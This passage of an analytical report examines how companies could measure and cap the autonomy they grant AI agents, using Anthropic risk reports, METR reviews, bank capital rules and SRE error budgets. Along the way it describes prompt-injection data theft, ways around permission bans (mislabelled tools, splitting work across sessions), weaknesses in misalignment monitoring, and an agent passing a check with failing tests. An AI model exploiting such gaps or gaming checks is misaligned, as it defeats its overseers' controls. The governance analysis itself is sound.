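In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board identified a related gap in Boeing's testing. Boeing had simulated how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake, but it left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The pilots on the two flights had to respond while all of these alarms were going off together.

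However, a committee that advised the US Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. Both conclusions can be true, because a review of the whole aircraft would still have missed the danger if it had used the same tests and the same assumptions about pilots. An AI company that reviews all its grants at once, but tests each of them separately, would make a similar mistake.

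### Anthropic's risk reports

The closest published equivalent in AI is the risk report that Anthropic's policy requires. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. In it, Anthropic must weigh benefits against risks, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and review earlier decisions. For example, if Anthropic began using a significantly riskier model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. It must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from the last report's description.

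These reports assess total risk, as a full review should, but they cover only catastrophic risks, and the required look-back extends only to the previous report. Anthropic could therefore meet the requirement without ever comparing its current models with a fixed baseline from 2023.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long assessment of misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. The assessment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its automated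 filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further lapses from the same document, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which an inventory of grants should find.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

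So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but little of the argument for it. This matters more for a recurring review than for a single decision. If a system is safe because it can't do much, each more capable version weakens the safety argument, and the company needs better evidence by the next review. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, limited capability is an assumption that should carry a warning.

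A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November and considered the danger that AI could greatly accelerate AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared almost four months after that date. According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation had by then already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, so even a careful review can describe a product that the company has since replaced.

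### Independent reviewers and real decisions

The team that granted a system's permissions has reasons to find them acceptable, and so do managers who promised the features to customers. Outside reviewers can help, but their independence depends on who pays them, whom they know, what they may see and what they may publish.

Anthropic's policy covers most of these. External reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family, romantic or shared-housing ties to its staff. When choosing reviewers, the company must consult its board and get approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers may publish their criticisms if they protect confidential information. But a full external review is mandatory only when a report both covers models that cross a high threshold for automating AI research and omits information important for judging the risk. The trust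 can also request one.

METR's October review took place under weaker terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, METR received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. Readers can learn more from a review on those terms because the reviewer can tell them when something important is missing.

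SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that none of this is enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its shared research centre hosts some of them. SE Gyges thinks that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, that METR is too small for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The last objection is hard to answer, since a company can usually stop inviting a reviewer. Still, the October review was highly critical despite those ties and a veto. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

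Independent reviewers also need a way to measure the risks they review. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature when researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest reviewers could disagree about such a risk after reading the same evidence. The email company has an easier task because it can count false payments.

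Reviewers can also gather their own evidence instead of judging the company's argument. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

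Some evidence suggests that reviews change what companies write. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the public version to be revised to match the later one. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, and again expected Anthropic to revise its public text.

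A change to a product would be stronger evidence that a review had an effect than a change to a document. Timing is an obstacle, because Anthropic's chief executive and responsible officer can approve a risk report before outside reviewers have finished. The policy says Anthropic will try to move towards completing external reviews before the board and trust consider the report. Incidents have had clearer effects than reviews. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a wave of misbehaviour by their models.

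The email company could make its review easier to judge by deciding beforehand how it will respond to each result. Managers might commit to requiring approval for all supplier payments again if expected losses exceed $150,000, unless they publish a reason inside the company for raising the ceiling. If the result is $180,000 and managers do neither, everyone can see that the review had no effect.

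A review that keeps every grant is harder to interpret, because the grants may all deserve to stay or the reviewers may have missed a problem. The company could test the reviewers by planting a known fault, such as the invoice loophole, in a copy of the product. If they approve the copy, managers should have much less confidence in their approval of the real product.

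## Adding up different kinds of autonomy

Before a company can set an autonomy budget, it has to decide what to count. The simplest unit is the grant, but if the email company allowed itself eight grants a year, permission to archive newsletters would use as much of the budget as permission to pay new suppliers. A team could also describe two permissions as one grant so that they count only once.

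Expected losses in dollars are easy to add up, but they depend on estimates of how often each error will happen, and it is hard to put a price on a private message that reaches the wrong person. Researchers have proposed several other measures, but each leaves out something an autonomy budget would need.

### What makes a grant large

A grant can be large in at least six ways:

- **Range of actions.** An assistant that books restaurants, travel and meetings can go wrong in more ways than one that only books meetings.
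- **Time without supervision.** An error in the first minute of a four-hour run can affect everything the assistant does afterwards.
- **Possible damage.** A false payment of $5,000 matters more than a missed newsletter.
- **Ease of undoing.** A user can restore an archived newsletter but can't take back an email that someone has read.
- **Number of agents.** If the assistant hands parts of a task to ten other agents, they can do far more before anyone looks, and the user may not know which one made a mistake.
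- **Number of users.** A fault that harms one user in 1,000 each year harms ten people in a product with 10,000 users and 1,000 people in a product with a million.

These can change separately, and some can change without a launch. If the product gains users, or a faster model does more in the same hour, the company's exposure grows even though it has granted nothing new.

### Four published measures

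Feng and colleagues' five user roles, from operator to observer, measure how much the user is involved. To isolate that dimension, they describe one agent with the same model, tools and task at all five levels. At the approver level, the agent contacts its user only for things like passwords and consequential decisions. At the observer level, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

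The levels deliberately leave out what the agent can access, whether a calculator or a bank account. Feng and colleagues also point out that an approver-level agent that needs only a simple click to start earning money by itself has risks similar to those of an observer-level agent. A product can also have several levels at once. The email assistant's user is an observer when the assistant archives newsletters and an operator when it drafts a difficult letter.

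Anthropic used a finer scale in its February 2026 study. Its model Claude scored 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, and automatically sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy.

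The study kept the two scores separate, so a company that wanted one number would have to choose how to combine them. Adding them ranks the reminders above the medical records, 9.3 to 7.6. Multiplying them ranks the medical records higher, about 14.1 to 12.9. We can't tell from the scores which method is right, because Anthropic gave Claude no strict criteria for each level and considers the results more useful for comparing actions than for judging any single score.

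The researchers also scored each call in isolation, so they couldn't see what a series of calls achieved together. They often couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and they left out groups of actions from too few customers. Averages can hide important cases. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six separate ceilings for each session of an agent's work. They cover how many times agents may pass the task on, the total "blast radius" (how much damage the agent's actions could cause), irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations of actions across different domains, and computing cost. Software outside the AI model enforces the ceilings, so the agent can't raise them. An agent that receives part of a task also inherits the record of what earlier agents have used.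 By default, its blast-radius ceiling is 70% of the previous agent's, so after three handovers the ceiling is about a third of the original.

This design handles the number of agents better than the other measures do. But its ceilings form an action budget, which limits what an agent does while running. They apply to each session separately, so a user who starts twenty sessions a day gets twenty budgets. None of the six ceilings limits time without supervision or the number of users.

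Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, treats autonomy in software development as something that uses up three scarce resources: money, reliability and human attention. For each task, the organisation should choose the plan with the highest value of:

expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention

The Greek letters are weights, which the organisation sets as a matter of policy. The plan must also meet any mandatory security and reliability rules.

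Suppose the email assistant can either pay an invoice alone or ask its user first. Both plans are worth $10 and cost $0.50 to run. Paying alone has an expected loss of $3, while asking first reduces that to $1 but takes two minutes of the user's time. If a dollar of cost and a dollar of expected loss count equally, paying alone scores $6.50. Asking first scores $7.50 if the company values a minute at $0.50, but only $4.50 if it values a minute at $2. The plans tie at $1 a minute, so a team could justify letting the assistant pay alone just by arguing that its users' time is worth more than that.

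Bhati offers the formula as a concept and has not tested it. It is a way to choose a plan for one task and does not limit the total over many tasks. Still, counting attention is an improvement, because all the grants a person must watch take time from the same day. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. A company could approve twelve grants that each need three minutes of checking a day without noticing that they add up to 36 minutes for each user.

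### The same tool in different hands

All of these measures are harder to apply when users choose their own settings. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their coding agents in eleven activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. Some 12% of respondents closely supervised the agent during testing, the activity that most often received high autonomy, and 13% let it plan independently, although planning received high autonomy least often.

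The remaining 70% of the variation may come from measurement error and from people varying their approach by activity. The respondents also used different agents, so some of the differences between people may be differences between products. But Anthropic found large differences among users of Claude Code alone, where experienced users switched on full auto-approve about twice as often as new ones.

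An autonomy budget can count what the product permits or what people let it do. Suppose the email company offers automatic payments and 5% of users switch them on. If that share later rises to 40%, the assistant makes many more payments without approval, but the list of permissions hasn't changed. Reviewers can check a limit on permissions before each launch, but they would need a limit based on use to detect this growth.

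### Ranks, weights and interactions

The five user roles rank agents by autonomy. An observer-level agent has more autonomy than an approver-level one, but the ranking doesn't show how much more, so adding levels gives meaningless totals. Suppose one assistant has two features at level 3, and another has one at level 1 and one at level 5. Both total 6. Renumbering the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep their order but change the totals to 8 and 17. The framework gives no reason to prefer either numbering.

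Some calculations do work with ranks. A company can report the highest level in the product, or count the features at level 4 or above, and renumbering the levels won't change the answer. It can also check whether a conclusion depends on the spacing between levels, as Wu and colleagues did for their survey. Their main analysis treated the five ratings as evenly spaced. A second analysis without that assumption gave almost the same result, with 29% of the variation between developers and 2% between activities.

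Even if the scores were true quantities, someone would have to choose the weights. This illustrative table compares two products, a research agent that works overnight and writes reports and a payment assistant that its user checks often. Higher scores mean more risk.

| | Time without supervision | Possible damage | Difficulty of undoing | Score with equal weights | Score with 60% on time and 20% on each of the others |
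|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Payment assistant | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

A limit of 5.5 blocks the payment assistant and allows the research agent under equal weights, but does the opposite under the other weights. If one product scored higher on every dimension, it would rank higher under any positive weights, but in most hard decisions neither product scores higher on all of them.

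Muruaga's scores for blast radius have the same problem. They give 40% of the weight to how many people or systems an action affects, 40% to how hard it is to undo and 20% to how sensitive the data is. Sending an external email scores 0.78 and a customer's personal record scores 0.72. If the weight on sensitivity rises above about 29% and the other two weights stay equal, the customer record scores higher than the email. A company that cares a lot about privacy could reasonably choose such a weight.

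Grants also interact, and weighting each grant separately cannot account for that. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow instructions hidden in the content and send the user's private data to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents become more exposed to attack as they gain tools and outside sources of data.

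Suppose that reading private mail would by itself cause expected losses of $2,000 a year, reading web pages $3,000 and sending messages $5,000. If the three together also allow data theft with expected losses of $40,000, the total is $50,000 rather than $10,000. The expected losses each permission adds then depend on the order in which the company grants them. Sending messages adds $5,000 if it comes first and $45,000 if it comes last, so a fixed price for each permission would be badly wrong in one case or the other.

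Checking every pair of grants wouldn't reveal this theft, because it requires all three. Other interactions reduce risk. If the assistant may look up suppliers in an official register, it should pay fewer false invoices. The sum of the separate risks can therefore be too low or too high.

### How banks turn unlike loans into one number

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A bank must hold enough capital, roughly its owners' money, to absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. To compare unlike loans, the bank multiplies each by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets.

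For example, a bank might have €100 million in mortgages weighted at 35% and €100 million in business loans weighted at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are €135 million, and if it has €13.5 million in capital, its capital ratio is 10%. If a new model reduced the weight on the business loans to 80%, the ratio would rise to 11.7%, although the bank's loans and capital would be the same.

Large banks may use their own models to estimate some of these risks if supervisors approve the models. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, examined how much the models' results differed in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (December 2013). Seventeen banks from nine countries ran their models on the same hypothetical portfolios of trades. For a broad portfolio of simpler products, the capital they calculated ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million.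 When the portfolio also included complex products, the range was €6.3 million to €19.7 million, so the highest figure was about three times the lowest.

Supervisors multiply the models' results by factors that differ between banks, but the range was still €6.3 million to €19.7 million when every bank had the same factor. The Basel Committee concluded that most of the variation came from the banks' own modelling choices. For one common risk measure, removing differences in three technical choices, such as how many years of data to use, reduced the variation by only about a third.

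The banks also disagreed about how much trades offset each other. This offsetting usually makes the risk of a whole portfolio less than the sum of the risks of its parts. On two of the main measures, the banks' estimates of the reduction for the broadest portfolio ranged from 60% to 87%, so one bank put the combined risk at 40% of the sum and another at 13%. Companies that tried to estimate how grants of AI autonomy interact would have much less data.

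An earlier round produced even larger differences. The Basel Committee (2013) published results from 15 banks in January, and a trade press article, *Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review*, reported that some banks' measures were 3% of the median and others more than 2,500%. Some models in that round were only for internal use and didn't have regulators' approval. Both rounds used hypothetical portfolios, so the results show how far banks' figures could differ, not how far they did in practice. The Committee didn't try to judge which banks were right, and it considered some variety healthy because identical models could make the financial system less stable.

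*Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), a Basel Committee study of ordinary lending, found that 32 banks ranked borrowers in much the same order but differed on how risky each one was. For some outlying banks, these differences could move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. The committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) found that predicted default rates were reasonably close to actual ones on average, but that some estimates in banks' models lacked empirical support.

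Reviewers of AI products may well have the same experience. They could easily agree that paying new suppliers is riskier than archiving newsletters but disagree about whether it is five or fifty times as risky. The email company could test this by having three teams score the same description of a fictional assistant. If the scores ran from 40 to 120, whether the assistant stayed under a limit of 100 would depend mostly on who scored it.

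In response to its findings, the Basel Committee kept the single number but proposed to narrow banks' modelling choices and require banks to disclose more. It also learned that a minimum requirement doesn't necessarily make results more consistent if the minimum depends on banks' estimates. An AI company that adds a backstop to its score should base the backstop on something people can count directly, such as dollars spent per day.

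### Alternatives to a single score

A company can avoid choosing weights by setting a separate cap for each dimension. The email company might allow payments of up to $500, runs of up to two hours and no more than three agents on a task. Each cap is easy to understand, but people have to keep track of them all, and the caps allow no trade-offs. A two-and-a-half-hour run that can only read files would break the rules, and a product just below every cap would pass even if the combination was dangerous.

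Teams can get around separate caps by splitting a $2,000 payment into four payments of $500, or a four-hour run into two two-hour runs. Muruaga's rule that agents inherit what earlier ones have used up prevents some of this within a session. Limits on totals per day or per user would also help.

A cap on the worst plausible loss replaces several limits with one. If the assistant can pay out at most $2,000 a day for each user, and users notice false payments within three days, one user could lose up to $6,000. The company's total depends on how many users a single fault could affect at once. The total would be up to $60,000 for ten users and $60 million for 10,000.

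Managers can easily understand such a figure, but it is only as reliable as the scenario behind it. A team could cut the estimated loss by two thirds by assuming that users notice false payments within a day, or could dismiss a fault that affects 10,000 people as implausible. The trading models in the Basel study also estimated losses in unusually bad conditions, so teams using this approach may well disagree as the banks did. The cap also ignores small, frequent losses. If a million users each lose $5 a year, the company's customers lose $5 million without any single event approaching the cap.

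A company can ban particular combinations of permissions instead of measuring risk. Meta proposes following an "Agents Rule of Two" until agents can reliably detect and refuse hidden instructions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally.

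The rule is easy to remember, but it can be very strict. Taken literally, it would have stopped the email company's first launch, because an assistant that sends acknowledgements already reads private mail, receives messages from strangers and writes to people outside. The rule also permits some dangerous pairs of properties. A booking agent that reads strangers' requests but has no access to private data or sensitive systems has only two of the properties, but a malicious request could make it reserve a hundred tables that nobody wants.

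Tests suggest that bans work well against the attacks they cover. Muruaga used a public set of attacks and assumed that the agent would obey the attacker. Without bans, all 544 attempts to steal data succeeded, and with a complete list of banned pairs, none did. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. Bans were less effective against attacks that cause harm directly. About 60.4% of these still succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action. These were artificial tests of Muruaga's own system, and the result for data theft depends on a complete list, which a company can't be sure it has.

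The lists were fairly short, with three to nine banned pairs for each area of work and up to eight longer banned sequences. But in a separate test of ordinary tasks, Muruaga's full system, which includes other checks besides the bans, reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by 8.6 percentage points when simulated human approval was available and by 13.9 points when it wasn't.

Bans also depend on tools being labelled correctly. In another set of tests, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the test's labels classed two tools for exporting data as tools for writing files. A team could mislabel tools in the same way on purpose. It could also read the data in one session and send it in another, since the system checks each session separately. Or it could describe the task so broadly that the description explicitly authorises both halves of a banned pair, which lifts the ban.

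The email company could combine these methods so that each covers a weakness of another. It might ban the assistant from paying a new supplier based on an outside email unless the user approves, and also limit total payments per user per day. The payment limit would still apply if an attacker found a combination that nobody had thought to ban. A weighted score could help reviewers decide which grants to examine first. Used this way, a wrong weight would waste some of their time but wouldn't lead them to approve a dangerous product.

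## Error budgets in site reliability engineering as a model

A company that can measure autonomy still has to decide what to do when the measurement gets too high. People who run large online services have dealt with a similar problem for about two decades. Many use an error budget, which is the amount of failure a service is allowed in a set period before new releases stop. Because it ties a measurement to launch decisions, it is an obvious model for an autonomy budget, although the two budgets count different things.

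### Service-level objectives

Site reliability engineering (SRE) began at Google as a way to run large services using software engineering methods. Ben Treynor Sloss, who coined the term, told Murphy in *In Conversation* that SRE is "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations function".

Developers want to release features quickly, while the people who keep the service running prefer fewer changes because changes often break things. Without an agreed standard, any risky release can turn into an argument between the two groups.

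*SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) explains how SRE replaces that argument with a number. A team first chooses a service-level indicator, a measurement of something users care about, such as the share of requests that succeed. It then sets a service-level objective (SLO), a target for the indicator over a set period. If the target is 99.9%, the error budget is the remaining 0.1%.

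| Target | Failures allowed per 1,000,000 requests | Equivalent total outage in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 6 hours 43 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 40 minutes |
| 99.95% | 500 | 20 minutes |
| 99.99% | 100 | 4 minutes |

Teams set the target below 100% because perfect reliability is impossible, most users wouldn't notice the last fraction of a percent, and a team that could never risk a failure could never update its service. The team may therefore spend its budget on new releases or anything else it likes.

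Google even avoids making a service too reliable. Its internal service Chubby, which helps other systems coordinate, failed so rarely that teams built products that couldn't work without it. Google now causes a controlled outage in any quarter when Chubby hasn't failed enough by itself, so that teams don't depend on it too heavily.

Google usually measures reliability over a rolling four-week window, so an outage stops counting after 28 days.

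### Google's example policy

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) turns this arithmetic into rules for an invented mobile game. The game receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks and has a 99.9% target, so 1,000 requests may fail. While the team stays within that number, it can release new server code every day and new versions of the app every week. If more than 1,000 requests fail, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service meets its target again.

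A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, here more than 200 failures, requires a postmortem, which is a written analysis of what went wrong. The postmortem must include at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. A release that caused 250 failures in a month with few other failures would require a postmortem, but releases would continue. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or about what the policy requires.

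The policy separates stopping releases from changing what developers work on. If the team's own bug used up the budget, developers must work on reliability. If a company-wide network failure used it up, they may continue building features. Thurgood describes the halt as permission to concentrate on reliability and says explicitly that it is not a punishment.

### Burn rate

A team shouldn't wait until the budget has gone before it reacts. Burn rate shows how quickly a service is using its budget:

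burn rate = current error rate ÷ error rate the budget allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. In *Applying the Escalation Policy*, Tipton and Bramley (2018) imagine a faulty release that raises errors to 0.15% on a service whose budget is 0.1%. The burn rate is 1.5, so a full 30-day budget lasts 20 days. By contrast, an hour in which half of all requests fail is equivalent to 30 minutes of total outage, which uses about 70% of the 43 minutes the same service is allowed in 30 days.

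A slow burn through the error budget can do more damage than a sudden outage, which is hard to miss. In Tipton and Bramley's example, the engineers get an alert on about day 5, blame the wrong cause and, on day 16, deploy a fix that doesn't work. By then the team has made two weeks of daily releases on top of the faulty one, so rolling back is impractical. A company that grants autonomy in small steps could end up in the same position if it responds only to large, sudden failures.

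Tipton and Bramley's policy also stops releases less readily than Thurgood's. It stops them only if the service has used up its 30-day budget and nobody has found the root cause. A severe outage with a known cause can exceed the budget without stopping any releases, because the policy is meant to favour fast development. Google published both policies in February 2018, so even within Google people disagreed about whether an exhausted budget was enough to justify a freeze.

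### How often teams enforce a freeze

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* presents the freeze as the normal result of using up the budget, with exceptions for urgent security and bug fixes. Google Cloud (2018) describes the freeze as a drastic last resort and suggests alternatives, such as agreeing to shift working time from features to reliability.

The large surveys don't show which of these is closer to ordinary practice. In McCoy and Forsgren's survey of 572 respondents, 46% used SLOs, and 90% of those users took some action after missing a target, most often an internal one. But the survey had no question about error budgets, and "some action" could mean much less than a freeze. *Survey Questions*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, also combines different responses to missed targets in a single statement, which covers doing improvement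 work, adjusting development work and changing priorities. A team that moved one task up its list could therefore agree with the statement, and so could a team that stopped every release.

GitLab, which sells a platform for software developers, sets out its rules in *Engineering Error Budgets*. It aims for 99.95% availability and allows each product group 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. A group that goes over must commit to reliability work and treat features as secondary. After three consecutive months over budget, the overrun goes on a meeting agenda and the company "may" restrict feature development further, but nothing in the rules stops releases automatically.

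A GitLab group can also get a temporary exception, for example because it has an important business goal and exceeding its error budget doesn't directly affect the platform's reliability. One group's exception lowered its target to 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes of failure instead of 20. The exception had a written reason and a review date, and it required approval from both product and infrastructure managers. This is a sensible way to handle exceptions, but it also shows that the target is negotiable.

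Commercial pressure works against release freezes. Vieiro (2018), in *How Atlassian Is Tackling Error Budgets, Agile Style*, reports that the software company had to win over people who found blocking releases heavy-handed. In a survey for Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2025* (2025), 41% of respondents said they often or always felt pressure to put release schedules ahead of reliability. Catchpoint sells monitoring tools, so it benefits when companies worry about reliability, but the finding is plausible. An engineer's account on tianpan.co describes an automatic block on releases that lasted one day, though a single anecdote doesn't show how common such reversals are.

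It is also unclear how much freezing releases helps. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2022* found that SRE practices predicted better reliability only once teams had adopted many of them. This correlation covers a whole set of practices, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a freeze. An AI company that copied the error budget without the monitoring and habits around it might gain very little.

### Google's autonomy levels for AI agents

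Google now uses error budgets to help decide what its AI agents may do. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes agents that investigate and repair faults in Google's live systems, and ranks the agents' autonomy on five levels.

| Level | What the AI agent may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Investigate, decide and act |
| L1 | Investigate and suggest a cause | Approve and carry out every repair |
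| L2 | Prepare a repair and carry it out once approved | Approve each repair |
| L3 | Decide and act alone in specific, well-defined situations | Handle new or complicated problems |
| L4 | Manage a whole incident, including unfamiliar ones, and try something else if the first repair fails | Set the limits within which agents work |

An agent called AI Operator works at two of these levels. It repairs minor incidents alone (L3) but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations (L2). Google has run it on thousands of incidents.

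Before an agent acts, other software assesses the action's risk, taking into account how much of the error budget is left, whether other incidents or releases are in progress, and the time of day. Moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe at night but dangerous when the rest of the region is busy. If the risk is too high, the software downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. In an emergency, engineers can revoke L3 permission for all agents at once.

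This automatic downgrade applies to one request. The agent keeps its L3 permission and may act alone again a minute later if conditions improve. The error budget is only one of several inputs, so Google does not automatically reduce an agent's standing autonomy when the budget runs out.

Promotion takes much longer. Agents that repair systems start at L2 and move up only for specific kinds of incident, after sustained and statistically significant success on cases that human experts have verified. A repair counts as correct only if it matches the verified answer exactly, including details such as which version of a program to restore, so a reasonable but vague suggestion to undo the last release would fail.

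A downgrade helps only if the engineer reviews the proposed repair carefully. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. A Google engineer who gets an occasional request during an incident probably pays more attention than someone clicking through dozens of routine prompts. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that people who review too much AI-written code start approving it without proper checks, and frequent downgrades could have the same effect. The paper doesn't report how often downgrades happen or how often engineers then reject the repair.

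### Agents that lose a level

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent would gain a standing level for a particular class of task by meeting measured requirements. It would automatically lose that level if a measurement crossed its threshold in later tests or real use, for instance because a new model handed back more unchecked work.

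Khan and K S's scheme also uses the same labels as Google's for different levels of autonomy. An L2 agent at Google needs approval for every repair, while an L2 agent in Khan and K S's scheme edits code without approval at each step. A company that adopted a limit such as "nothing above L2" would have to specify which scheme it was using.

Khan and K S tested their measurements on 45 sessions from a single developer. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. Of 322 tasks that an agent had marked complete after editing, 42.2% had such a check, compared with the 95% they propose to require for their L3. The gap suggests that the requirement would have a real effect, at least for this developer.

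Nobody has yet shown that the demotion rule works. Khan and K S's prototype can observe agents but not restrict them. It also detects only whether a check ran, so an agent could meet the requirement with a series of failed tests. They list this as the first thing to fix.

### Failures and permissions

An error budget counts failures that have already happened, while an autonomy budget counts the permission a company gives before anything has gone wrong. If the email company used only an error budget, it could keep granting autonomy as long as few users reported problems. All twelve launches, including permission to pay new suppliers, could pass before the first large fraud happened.

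A dangerous situation can exist for weeks without causing any errors. In an article for the computing association USENIX, Google engineers describe a case from 2021 in which automated software decided, from faulty data, to cut a critical service's computing resources far below what it needed. The software waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could object, but it didn't notify anyone, and the cut caused a major outage. Until then the service worked normally, so its error budget would not have shown the danger.

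Failures are also easier to recognise on a website. When a page doesn't load, the server usually records an error, but when the assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the mail server records a successful delivery. The company would have to find such mistakes through complaints or by checking samples, and samples can easily miss them. If 100 of 200,000 payments are wrong and reviewers check 2,000 at random, they should expect to find one.

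An assistant's mistakes also differ in seriousness. In Thurgood's policy, each failed request uses one unit of the budget, which is reasonable when most failures mean a player has to try again. The assistant's mistakes would need different weights, which again raises the problem of combining unlike risks in one score.

Errors also leave the rolling window after four weeks, whereas a grant stays in force until someone withdraws it. If the email company counted grants over a rolling year, its count at the end of the sixth quarter would be eight, although the assistant would still have all twelve permissions. A service that stops releasing new code often becomes more reliable as its old errors drop out of the count, but an assistant that gets no new grants keeps exactly as much permission as before.

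*Energy as a Service-Level Objective* (2026) considers a similar budget for the energy that software uses and leaves open whether it should reset, accumulate or work as a threshold. For AI autonomy, a limit on new permissions can reset each period, but a limit on the total number in force can't, because permissions don't expire when the period ends.

An unspent error budget is also a reason to take more risk, since the team has reliability to spare. That reasoning doesn't carry over well to autonomy. If a team ends the quarter with one grant left in its allowance, it has no reason to give the assistant another permission unless users would benefit.

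### Harms that are too rare to count

Error budgets work best when failures are common enough to measure. A service with a million requests a month and a 99.9% target can have hundreds of errors in that time, so a change in the rate soon shows up. The most serious mistakes an AI agent could make may happen only once in 100,000 actions, or less often, so a team can go a long time without seeing one.

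Suppose each payment has the same independent chance p of causing serious harm. The chance that n payments in a row cause none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When the rate of harm p is small, its 95% upper bound after n clean payments is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. After 1,000 clean payments, the bound is 0.3%, or one in 333. To support a rate below one in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 clean payments. If one payment causes harm, the company needs about 474,000 payments in total.

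At 1,000 payments a day, reaching 300,000 payments would take 300 days. The email company would change the assistant at least six more times before it had the evidence, and much of that evidence would come from older versions. A company with 100,000 payments a day would need only three days. But at that scale, a rate just under one in 100,000 means almost one serious harm every day, so the company would need to show a much lower rate.

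Both calculations are optimistic because they assume that the company notices every harm and that one failure doesn't make others more likely. If the company notices only half of the harms, it needs about 600,000 payments with no detected harm to support the same conclusion. Failures also aren't independent, because a scammer who discovers an invoice layout that fools the assistant will use it on thousands of people. Even a very long clean record from before the discovery would be little help in predicting harm in the following week.

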